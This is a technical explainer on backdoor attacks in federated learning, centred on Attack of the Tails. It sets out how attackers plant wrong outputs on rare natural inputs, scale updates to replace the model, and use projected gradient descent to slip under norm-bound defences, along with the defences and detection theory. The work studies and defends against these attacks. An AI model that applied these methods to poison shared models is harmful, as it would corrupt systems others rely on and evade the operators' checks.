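# Edge-case backdoor attacks: planting errors on rare inputs, and why they are hard to detect and remove

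## Backdoors in federated learning before 2020

An edge-case backdoor attack manipulates a machine-learning model during training so that it gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer on certain rare, natural inputs and behaves normally on everything else. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced the attack for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together while each keeps its data to itself. The paper built on work from 2016 to 2019 on how federated learning works and how a single dishonest party can corrupt the model.

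### Triggers and natural inputs

An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that the model gives a chosen wrong output on chosen inputs and its other outputs stay intact. Owners usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. This tends to miss a backdoor because the score looks normal if those examples don't include the chosen inputs.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and accepts it if it scores well enough on the customer's own test images. Acting as a dishonest firm, they added altered images to the training data for a classifier of US traffic signs. These were copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note added to the sign, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.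 Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so the customer's test would have given little reason for suspicion. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is a trigger, a pattern that someone adds to an input when the model is in use to activate the backdoor. To use a trigger, an attacker has to alter the input, by putting a sticker on the sign or editing the image.

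Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed a backdoor that works without altering the input. Their backdoored image classifier labels green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds, even when neither the car nor the photograph has been modified. They called such backdoors "semantic" because the model responds to something in the scene itself. They argued that these are more dangerous than doctored inputs. An attacker who wanted self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign would otherwise have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor makes every deployed model misread the unaltered advertisement. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) still divides backdoors into artificial and semantic ones and uses green cars as its semantic example. The term "semantic" also covers features that only the attacker would bring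 into a scene, such as a special hat, but edge-case backdoors are like the green-car example in that they respond to inputs that occur without the attacker's involvement.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. A phone holds typed messages and photographs that would be useful for training a keyboard or a photo app, but its owner may not want to upload them. In federated learning, the data stay on the phone (the "client"), and a central server coordinates the training in rounds.

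At the start of a round the server picks a random selection of clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains this model further on its own data. It then sends back its client update, the difference between the model it ends with and the global model it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write this last step, in slightly fuller notation, as

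$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the global model's weights in round $t$ (the numbers that training adjusts), $S_t$ for the selected clients, $n_k$ for the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $\Delta_k$ for its update. The server learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the model along the average update.

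With ten clients that hold equal amounts of data, and $\eta = 1$, the formula reduces to averaging the ten updates. As an invented example, suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in a backdoored model trained by an attacker who controls one of the clients. The attacker's update is +0.30. If training has nearly converged, the nine honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they mostly cancel; say they sum to +0.01. The new value is 0.50 + (0.30 + 0.01)/10 = 0.531. The global model has moved about a tenth of the way towards the attacker's, and in the next round the server will probably select other clients, whose updates may well undo that change.

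Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, measured this dilution on a collection of small clothing images, with ten clients that all took part in every round. The attacker wanted only to have one picture of a sandal classified as a sneaker. The researchers put 1,000 copies of the picture, with the wrong label, into one client's training data, but this had no effect on how the global model classified it.

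### Replacing the whole model

The server in federated learning accepts whatever update a client sends, so an attacker who controls a client can either tamper with its training data, which is called data poisoning, or submit an arbitrary update, which is called model poisoning.

In the example, the attacker can anticipate the division by ten and multiply his update by ten beforehand. He sends +3.00, and the new weight is 0.50 + (3.00 + 0.01)/10 = 0.801, almost exactly the value in his own model. The same happens to every other weight at once. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement. In general, if the attacker is client 1 and wants the global model to become $w^*$, he sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$ with the boost factor $\beta = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k / (\eta n_1)$, which is 10 here. Putting this into the averaging formula gives

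$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \neq 1} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

so the result misses the attacker's model only by the contribution of the honest clients. That contribution is small when training has nearly converged. Early in training it is not. If each of the nine honest clients were still moving the weight by +0.20, the new value would be 0.50 + (3.00 + 1.80)/10 = 0.98, well away from 0.80.

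Researchers disagreed about how well model replacement works in early rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacing the full model is ineffective before convergence, and preferred to scale up only the part of the update that served the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held that replacement works in any round, though better near convergence, and objected that Bhagoji's method needs the attacker to take part in every round. In their tests, backdoors from very early rounds faded quickly. This may not help defenders much, since federated models often keep training while in use and spend much of their life close to convergence.

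Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their main image experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The images included 30 of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes, and 12 of cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The researchers held back three of each kind, which they rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images, and gave the rest only to the attacker. After a single attacker took part in a single round, the model immediately labeled almost 100% of the test images "bird", with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. That rate declined gradually over later rounds. An attacker who poisoned his data but did not scale his update failed to introduce the backdoor.

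The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car backdoor. The researchers guessed that green cars are closer to what honest participants hold, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor. This is weak evidence because each backdoor had only three original test images, but a second experiment gave a similar result. In that experiment, the model predicted the next word in Reddit posts, and the attacker wanted it to complete a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word of his choosing, here "delicious". Backdoors attached to common phrases tended to disappear sooner. Rarer wording also made the attacker's update smaller, as measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" reduced the norm the attacker needed from 53.3 to 26.7.

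### What the server cannot see

In the example above, the server could easily spot an update of +3.00 among nine tiny ones, but in practice it may never see individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides them, because an update can leak private data. For example, a language model typically has weights that change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user recently typed.

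In this protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a mask, a long string of random numbers. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Each masked update looks like noise to the server, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the updates together, leaving the correct sum. Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that lose their connection halfway through. In the ten-client example, the server could calculate that the updates sum to 3.01, but not that one client contributed 3.00, or which client did.

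Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that clients would follow the protocol honestly and that the threat to privacy came from the server, so their protocol does not check what goes into the sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, lists among the protocol's limitations that it cannot force clients to submit well-formed inputs.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that inspecting updates would help much, even if the server could do it. One person's photographs or messages are seldom typical of the population, so honest updates differ widely, and a server that rejected every odd-looking update would reject many honest ones. In one of their tests, which started from a global model with 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 honest participants at least once submitted a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

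### Clipping and noise

Sun and colleagues tried a remedy that does not require the server to judge what an update contains. Model replacement needs a large update, so the server can limit the size of all of them. Under a norm bound $M$, it replaces each update $\Delta$ by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \|\Delta\| / M)}$$

which leaves updates with a norm below $M$ alone and shrinks larger ones to exactly $M$. This is norm clipping. In the one-weight example, a bound of 0.30 cuts the attacker's +3.00 back to +0.30, the honest updates pass unchanged, and the weight ends at 0.531, as if the attacker had never scaled anything.

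Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of EMNIST with handwritten digits from 3,383 people, roughly 100 images each. Each writer was one client, which made the spread of data realistic, since people write differently. The server selected 30 clients a round. The attacker tried to make the model read sevens as ones, but only those written by a chosen group of people. The basic set-up had 30 target writers and about 300 target images. In an important departure from the earlier experiments, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the target sevens, so that honest training could repair the model after an attack.

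With no defence, the attack's success depended heavily on how many clients the attacker controlled. The attack had considerable success when one attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients, but its success declined when the share was below 1%. The backdoor was also harder to plant when it targeted more writers.

The researchers next tested a bound on the norm of each client's update. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so a bound of 3 would rarely affect them. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the bound and always used all of it. Even so, a bound of 3 largely stopped the attack, with almost no loss on the main task. With 30 clients in a round, a lone attacker could shift the global model by a norm of only 0.1.

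A bound of 5 was too loose to work alone, but it helped once the server also added a little Gaussian noise to every weight. The paper gives the noise level, 0.025, as a variance in one place and apparently as a standard deviation in another. Sun and colleagues called this combination "weak" differential privacy. Full differential privacy adds enough noise to hide whether any one person took part, and that much noise tends to damage the model, so they wanted to add only enough to weaken a backdoor.

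*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the EMNIST experiment and broadly confirmed its results. After 300 rounds, the attack succeeded on about 88% of its targets without a defence and 16% with a bound of 5 and noise. Bounding worked less well on text. On Reddit comments, the attacker still had success rates of 60% to 70% with a bound of 10.

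Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already reported less promising results for clipping and noise in an experiment on Reddit text. With 1,000 participants per round, their attack survived both defenses if the attacker controlled 50 participants, and settings strict enough to defeat it greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The two teams used different tasks and different numbers of attackers, and honest users in the Reddit experiment were unlikely to have data that would correct the attacker's sentences. It is hard to say which of these differences explains the disagreement.

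### The view at the end of 2019

At the end of 2019, it was reasonable to think that poisoned data alone achieved little. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, an attacker who could only poison data needed 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. For word prediction, their paper says in one passage that such an attacker needed 400 of 80,000 participants (0.5%) and in another that he needed 2.5%, while model replacement needed only 8 participants. Sun and colleagues noted that a realistic system might have ten million phones or more, and even 1% of ten million is 100,000 compromised devices. An attacker with fewer devices would have to scale up his updates, and a simple limit on the size of updates seemed enough to stop him.

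Sun and colleagues claimed this only for known attacks. They wrote that an attacker might design the most harmful update that fits within the bound, or spread the attack over several rounds. Norm bounds were also hard to enforce under secure aggregation, because the server cannot measure the norm of a client's update. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its hidden update respects the bound, and efficient ways of doing this were still a research problem. *RoFL* (2021), which took up that problem, still described the value of norm bounds against targeted attacks as unclear.

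The encouraging result also came from attacks on images of the digit seven, which are common in digit datasets. Honest clients held many correctly labelled sevens, so their updates corrected the model after each attack. *Attack of the Tails* chose inputs for which honest clients have few or no correctly labelled examples.

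## How the 2020 attack chooses its inputs, and how the model limits the choice

In *Attack of the Tails*, Hongyi Wang, Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues took their target inputs from the tail of the data, meaning inputs a model could receive but rarely does. They built five sets of these inputs by hand. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has an airplane class but no Southwest Airlines planes, they downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes and labelled them "truck". For a digit classifier, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labelled them as ones. For a classifier of everyday objects, they collected photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume and gave them an irrelevant label. They also attacked two language models. One classifies tweets as positive or negative, and they wanted it to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos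 as negative. The other predicts the next word, and the goal was for it to end sentences about Athens with an unflattering word, as in "Roads in Athens are terrible".

### Rare inputs with clear labels

Wang and colleagues define their targets through $P_X$, the distribution of the inputs that the model meets. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ is a p-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x_i) \le p \quad \text{for every } i,$$

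where $p$ is small but greater than zero. The definition puts no condition on the labels, so the attacker can fill in whatever wrong answer he wants.

The paper excludes the case $p = 0$, which covers inputs of a kind that the task does not contain at all, such as a photograph of a frog given to a digit classifier. It does so because earlier work had found such inputs easier to detect. Read literally, the inequality $P_X(x_i) \le p$ still allows them, since zero is also at most $p$. The intended condition is evidently $0 < P_X(x_i) \le p$.

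None of the five sets occurs in the matching training or test data either, yet Wang and colleagues count them as natural inputs for the task. This makes sense if $P_X$ describes what users might submit and the dataset is only a sample of that. A user may well submit a photo of a Southwest plane, even though CIFAR-10 does not contain one.

An edge case is an input that rarely occurs, meaning that $P(x)$ is low. It differs from a borderline case, whose label is uncertain, as measured by $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a post office sorting machine reads 100,000 digits a day, including 500 hasty scrawls that could be either a one or a seven, and five sevens in an ornate, old-fashioned hand that anyone can read. The attack targets inputs like the ornate sevens, which are much rarer than the scrawls but have a clear label. Wang and colleagues describe such inputs as seemingly easy and say that the model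 would normally classify them correctly. A backdoor on inputs that the model gets wrong anyway would do little extra harm.

The Swedish digits probably meet this last condition only in part. The researchers who compiled them into the ARDIS dataset trained a standard image classifier on MNIST, a widely used collection of modern handwritten digits. It classified only 58.8% of the ARDIS digits correctly, and sevens were among the digits it often misclassified, typically as twos. Wang and colleagues attacked a different network trained on a different digit collection, so the figure may not apply to theirs, but their network would probably have misclassified some of the target sevens even without the attack.

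### Why a density needs coordinates

A sentence has a probability, such as one in a million. Researchers usually treat an image's pixel brightnesses as continuous numbers, so any one exact image has probability zero, and $P_X(x)$ has to stand for a density, the probability per unit of volume around $x$. The value of a density depends on the units. If people's heights spread evenly between 1.5 and 2 metres, the density is 2 per metre or 0.02 per centimetre. A limit such as $p = 0.01$ therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified choice of coordinates, including their units.

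A change of units at least leaves the ranking alone, because it multiplies every density by the same factor. Other changes of coordinates can reverse it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, started from the standard formula for the density after an invertible change of coordinates $f$:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x) \right|^{-1}$$

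In an invented example, a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks nine times rarer. Recording $x^3$ instead loses no information, because the cube root recovers $x$. Dividing the original density by the derivative $3x^2$ gives the new density, $2/(3x)$, which is 0.74 when $x$ is 0.9 and 6.7 when $x$ is 0.1. Now 0.1 looks nine times more common than 0.9.

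Le Lan and Dinh showed that, under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates can give every point the same density or rank the points by density in any order. This holds even if the density is known perfectly, so better estimation would not help. They concluded that people who use density to find unusual inputs are assuming something about which coordinates matter, and should state that assumption.

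The share of inputs that belong to a group does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a Southwest plane, that is true in any coordinates. A definition based on such shares would have been firmer, but they are hard to measure in federated learning because no one sees all the clients' data together. Wang and colleagues instead measured density, using coordinates that the model supplies.

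### Scoring a candidate with the model's own features

The attack's test borrows from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which proposed a way to recognise unusual inputs. The attacker needs a trained classifier, some ordinary examples and a set of candidate inputs. A client in federated learning already has the first two, because he receives the global model and holds his own data.

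He begins by running the ordinary examples through the network and recording the output of its penultimate layer. By this point the network has condensed the image into a list of numbers, its features $z$, from which the final layer calculates a score for each class. (The published paper says "last layer", but the first version of *Attack of the Tails* says "penultimate", as does the usual description of the borrowed method.)

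Next he fits a Gaussian mixture to these features, with as many components as there are classes. Written out, the estimated density is

$$\hat{p}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

For digits, the number of components $K$ is 10. Each component describes a cloud of points, ideally one cloud per digit. The cloud's centre is $\mu_k$, its spread in each direction is $\Sigma_k$, and the share of examples in it is $\pi_k$. Finally, the attacker passes each candidate through the same network, calculates $\ln \hat{p}(z)$ from its features, and drops the candidates that score too high.

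Describing a class as a Gaussian cloud has some support. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that assigning images to the nearest cloud classifies them about as well as the network's own final layer, or better. There are often too few examples to estimate a separate spread for each class. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the common remedy, which is to give each class its own centre but use one $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score then depends mostly on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, which is the distance relative to the cloud's spread.

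A made-up network with two features and two classes shows which inputs the score picks out. Suppose the ones cluster around (0, 0) and the sevens around (6, 0), each with a spread of 1 in every direction, and the two digits are equally common. The boundary between the classes is then the line where the first feature equals 3, halfway between the two clusters.

| Candidate | Features | Log density | Probability that it is a seven |
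|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seven | (5.5, 0.5) | −2.8 | almost 1 |
| Scrawl between a one and a seven | (3, 0) | −6.3 | 0.5 |
| Ornate seven | (6, 6) | −20.5 | almost 1 |

The ornate seven is as far from the boundary as the most typical seven, so the model assigns its label with high confidence. But it lies far from both clouds, and its density is about 50 million times lower than the ordinary seven's. The scrawl's label is uncertain, but its density is much higher than the ornate seven's. A search for uncertain predictions would therefore find the scrawl and miss the ornate seven.

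Wang and colleagues applied the test to a classifier trained on MNIST. They compared the MNIST test images with the ARDIS digits, which Swedish priests had written with dip pens between 1895 and 1970. The compilers of ARDIS had cleaned these images and converted them to MNIST's size and grey scale. The MNIST images had much higher log densities, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the ARDIS digits could safely serve as an edge-case set. The comparison supports this for the two collections as wholes, but it gives no cut-off for deciding whether a single image is rare enough.

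Because the score comes from the model's own features, the same picture can be an edge case for one model and not for another. ARDIS sevens are unusual for a model trained on modern digits, but a model trained on Swedish archives would probably give them features close to those of its other sevens. The ARDIS paper did not measure densities, but its network, trained on 6,600 ARDIS digits, classified 98.6% of the remaining ones correctly. An attacker targeting a model built for archivists would therefore probably have to choose other inputs.

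His score is only a rough guide to what is rare among all clients. He fits the clouds to his own ordinary examples, which may not be typical, so an input that he scores as rare may be common among other clients. The features also shift as training continues. Still, the model's features are sensible coordinates, because the same paper proves a bound that requires larger weight changes when a target and an ordinary input have similar features.

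### What the attacker cannot choose

An edge-case attacker does not alter inputs when the model is in use, so the attack works only when users submit a target input. Suppose a photo app handles 50 million pictures a day and one in a million shows a target. The backdoor produces 50 wrong answers a day. If the target is a thousand times rarer, it produces one every 20 days. Wang and colleagues do not expect such failures to be frequent or to affect many people, but they point out that the failures would affect small groups, such as people of a particular ethnic group or people whose handwriting is uncommon in the United States.

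The target inputs must also be rare in honest clients' correctly labelled data, because training on them would correct the model. In the standard experiments, only the attacker held target inputs. In a variant on CIFAR-10, the attacker held 100 Southwest images, and five of the 200 honest clients each held 20 correctly labelled ones. In all five tasks, the attack became weaker as honest clients held a larger share of the target inputs.

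These two limits conflict because the people who submit an input may also train on it. The conflict is clearest in next-word prediction, where anyone who types a sentence about Athens also supplies the correct next word. If many users write a sentence, many clients will therefore train the model to complete it correctly. The conflict is weaker with photographs, because a user can ask a model what a picture shows without labelling it, so an attacker probably has more freedom with images than with text.

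A trigger does not restrict the attacker in this way. The yellow square in the traffic-sign experiment worked on stop signs in general, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the few-pixel trigger they also tested can be applied to any image. Without a trigger, an attacker can't make a model misread ordinary stop signs, because honest clients have many correctly labeled examples. He also can't choose a particular picture for the model to misread and count on it being rare. Triggers can be harder to train, though. In their pixel-pattern experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to use 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds.

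### Three versions of the attack

The attacker wants a model that is accurate on the ordinary data $D$ and gives the labels he chose for the inputs in $D_{\text{edge}}$. Wang and colleagues tested three ways to produce such a model, which differ in how much of the client he has to control.

The simplest method is data poisoning. The attacker replaces the data on his device with a mix of mislabelled edge cases and correctly labelled ordinary examples, and the unmodified software trains on it as usual. The ordinary examples keep the model accurate on its main task. He needs no knowledge of the server or the other clients, but he cannot control how far this training moves the weights, so his update may be large enough to stand out.

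If the attacker can also change the training software, he can keep his model close to the global one. He picks a distance $\delta$ that he expects the server to accept. Whenever his model moves further than $\delta$ from the global one during training, he shrinks the difference back to $\delta$, as norm clipping would, and continues training. This method is called projected gradient descent. Because training continues after each correction, it can produce a model that carries the backdoor within $\delta$, whereas a server that clips once after training may remove much of the backdoor. Sun and colleagues had already suggested this as a stronger attack than plain model replacement.

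The last version combines projection with the scaling used in model replacement. In the earlier example with ten equal clients and a single weight, suppose the server allows changes of up to 0.30. The attacker trains a model that differs from the global one by at most 0.03 and sends ten times the difference, so the global model ends up close to the attacker's. With scaling, however, the whole backdoor has to fit into a change of 0.03, and the attacker needs a good estimate of how much data the selected clients hold in total.

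### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed *Attack of the Tails* for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it. All three favoured accepting it and kept their ratings after reading the authors' replies, but some of their objections concern the basic question of what counts as an edge case.

One reviewer found the construction of the edge-case set "loosely defined". In the density test, ARDIS digits had scored low under a model of MNIST, but the reviewer suspected that almost any image from outside MNIST would too, including CIFAR-10 photographs. The authors agreed that such photographs would work as a backdoor, but answered that people are unlikely to give photographs to a digit classifier, which makes that attack less practical. They also conceded that building a good edge-case set is not trivial.

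The objection is a good one. The test sets a maximum density but no minimum, so it cannot distinguish a rare digit from something that is not a digit. The attacker has to make that distinction by judging what users will submit. In the experiments, the researchers made this judgment by hand, and it seems sound for Southwest planes and Swedish digits. But relying on it means that the formal definition played little part in choosing the inputs.

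Another reviewer asked whether the edge-case sets occupy as tiny a part of the input space as one of the paper's theoretical results assumes. The authors pointed to the density plot for ARDIS and said the attack's success also supported the assumption. Neither answer is enough. Low density at certain points doesn't show how large the region around them is or how often users' inputs fall in it. And if the attack's success is taken as proof that its inputs were rare, rarity can't also be used to explain that success. The authors said they had added density measurements for the other datasets, but the main text of the published paper still plots only the digits. They also suggested that if accuracy on a representative test set has not suffered, the backdoor must be small. This check is reasonable but limited, since it is the same one that fails to reveal a backdoor.

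The first of these reviewers also asked what was new, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already backdoored natural inputs such as cars with racing stripes. The authors replied that a natural feature need not be rare. For example, airplanes against a blue sky are common, but planes of the Icelandic airline WOW are rare. They suspected that poisoned data alone had failed in the earlier experiments because striped cars were not "edge-case enough".

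The explanation is hard to accept on this evidence, although the distinction is real. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had images of striped cars, just as only the later attacker had images of Southwest planes. Striped cars may lie closer to ordinary cars in the model's features than Southwest planes do to ordinary planes, but neither team measured this. The earlier attacker also had only 18 images of striped cars, in experiments that ran for 100 rounds, while the later one had 784 training images of Southwest planes, counting rotated copies, and up to 500 rounds. The paper itself offers another explanation, that data poisoning works poorly when too few of the attacker's examples are edge cases.

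The earlier paper had also observed that backdoors on unusual inputs tend to last longer. Wang and colleagues went further by treating rarity as the condition for success, proposing a way to measure it, and choosing inputs by it. This was a smaller step than a new kind of backdoor, but it was useful because it gave later researchers something they could vary and test.

The same reviewer wanted a comparison with triggers, since inputs with a trigger also nearly always lie outside the dense regions of the data. The authors declined, arguing that a trigger requires access to the input when the model is in use, while an attacker in federated learning has at most access to training. That is a reason someone might prefer an edge-case backdoor, but a weak reason to leave out the experiment. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign without access to the car's computer, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues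 had tested both kinds of backdoor in the same federated set-up. In that test, data poisoning with a pixel pattern failed completely, even though honest clients held no images with the pattern. This would be surprising if low density alone made a backdoor easy to plant. One possible explanation is that a few altered pixels hardly change the features of a model that has not yet learned the trigger, so the altered image still lies in the dense middle of its true class. Comparing densities and success rates for both kinds of input could have tested this.

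## What has been proved about detecting such backdoors, 2020 to 2024

*Attack of the Tails* presents an attack and three mathematical results. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a backdoor exists and limits on how far the weights must move to create it. Propositions 1 and 2 concern a defender who receives a finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

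An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. An edge-case attacker instead changes the model and leaves the inputs unaltered. Theorem 1 shows that, under certain assumptions, if small alterations to the edge cases would make the model give the attacker's labels, then a change to the weights can produce the same labels without altering the inputs. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the size of that change.

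The proof changes the weights of a single layer. Each layer of a network multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights. Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}$ the list that reaches this layer when the input is $x$, called the activations. Suppose that a small alteration to the edge case $x_i$ produces the attacker's label, and that it changes the activations at layer $l$ by $\varepsilon_i^{(l)}$. The attacker needs a change of weights $\Delta$ with

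$$\Delta\, x_j^{(l)} = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary } x_j, \qquad \Delta\, x_i^{(l)} = W_l\, \varepsilon_i^{(l)} \ \text{ for every edge case } x_i.$$

The equations on the left keep the layer's output for ordinary inputs exactly as it was. The equations on the right make its output for each unaltered edge case equal to its old output for the altered version. The later layers have not changed, so they turn that output into the attacker's label.

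In an invented example, a layer receives two numbers and produces one score. Its weights are (1, 0), so the score equals the first number. The rest of the network outputs "seven" if the score exceeds 0.9 and "one" otherwise. An ordinary seven reaches the layer as (1, 0) and an ornate seven as (1, 1), so both score 1. Lowering the ornate seven's first number by 0.2 would make an adversarial example, because the score would fall to 0.8. The attacker can instead change the weights to (1, −0.2). The ordinary seven still scores 1, but the unaltered ornate seven now scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the network classifies it as a one.

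If the ornate seven were represented as (1, 0.1), a tenth as far from the ordinary one, the second weight would have to be −2 to lower the ornate seven's score by the same 0.2. The attacker would therefore have to change that weight ten times as much.

Wang and colleagues turn this into general bounds. In the form that their proof supports, these are

$$\max_{i,j} \frac{\|W_l\, \varepsilon_i^{(l)}\|}{\|x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}\|} \;\le\; \|\Delta\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

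where $i$ runs over the edge cases and $j$ over the ordinary inputs. $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $\Delta$ can lengthen a list of numbers, $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the alterations to the inputs, and $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge cases. The last quantity, $\rho$, is the smallest singular value of the matrix $X$, which has the activations of one input in each row, ordinary inputs and edge cases alike. It is close to zero when one row is nearly a combination of the others.

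The lower bound comes from subtracting the equation for an ordinary input from the equation for an edge case, which gives $\Delta(x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}) = W_l\, \varepsilon_i^{(l)}$. If the two inputs have similar activations, $\Delta$ must be large to turn the small difference between them into the required change of output. The upper bound assumes that no layer increases the length of a vector, so an alteration of size $\varepsilon$ has size at most $\varepsilon$ at layer $l$. Together, the alterations for all the edge cases have size at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$, and solving the equations multiplies this by at most $1/\rho$.

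| Activations of the ornate seven | Distance from the ordinary seven | Lower bound | Change needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

Both the preprint and the published paper misprint the lower bound. The numerator is printed as $W_l\,(x+\varepsilon(x))^{(l)}$, the layer's whole output for the altered input, but it should be only the change in that output. In the first row of the table, the misprinted bound would require a change of at least 0.8, although 0.2 is enough.

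The distances in the lower bound are between activations, so they depend on the model. If the model represents a photograph much like ordinary ones, the attacker needs a large change to the weights, which a norm bound may block, even if the photograph looks very unusual to a person.

However, the bound applies only to backdoors built this way. The construction copies the output for the adversarial example exactly, which is more than the attacker needs. In the first row of the table, a second weight of −0.11 would lower the score to 0.89, enough to change the answer. The attacker could also spread the change over several layers. The preprint claims only that the construction fails when edge cases and ordinary inputs are too close, while the published version claims that the change to the model "cannot be small", which does not follow. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*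 (2026) later derived the exact minimum change to a single layer in feedforward networks whose later layers are locally invertible. It also gives a looser bound for changes to several layers at once. Both results depend on the model's margin, or how far it is from changing its answer.

### The assumption behind Theorem 1

Theorem 1 assumes that the matrix $XX^\top$ is invertible, which requires that no input's activations be a linear combination of the other inputs' activations. This is possible only if the number of inputs in the dataset is no larger than the number of activations the layer receives for each input. The invented example is exactly at this limit, with two inputs and two activations each. If the data also contained an ordinary input with activations (0.5, 0.2), the attacker would have to keep the outputs for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2) exactly as they were, and the only $\Delta$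 that does this is zero.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Attack of the Tails* doubted that the assumption holds in practice, because the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated. The reply to the review described a test on a fully connected network of width 2,000 trained on MNIST. For 1,000 randomly chosen images, the first-layer activations had rank 1,000, so the matrix was invertible.

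This test was too easy because it used half as many images as the layer has units. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the final layer of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked receives only 512 numbers, so the assumption fails there even for their 784 Southwest training images alone. Most of that network's other layers are convolutional, and the theorem covers only fully connected networks. The assumption could hold for a few hundred ordinary inputs, but the theorem would then guarantee unchanged outputs only for those inputs, and a backdoor has to preserve the network's outputs on ordinary inputs in general.

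A model may still be vulnerable when the assumption fails, because an attacker only needs to preserve the labels of ordinary inputs and can let the layer's outputs shift a little. With weights of (1, −0.2), for example, the added ordinary one would score 0.46 instead of 0.5, and the network would still classify it as a one. Theorem 1 does not show that an attacker can preserve labels this way on a large dataset, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

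Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. Guaranteeing that no small change to the weights creates a backdoor would also guarantee that the model has no adversarial examples of the corresponding size, and nobody knows how to build such models in general. The argument is sound for such guarantees where the assumption holds. But a defender may not need a guarantee, because a server can refuse the attacker's update or discover the backdoor later, even though the model remains vulnerable to small changes.

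### Proposition 1 and the worst case

Suppose a defender receives a network $f$ and has a function $g$ that gives the correct label for every input, where an input is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. In Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues treat the search for a backdoor as the question of whether $f$ and $g$ agree on all inputs. They prove that this question is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. A fast method for answering it in every case would therefore also give fast methods for 3-SAT and a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

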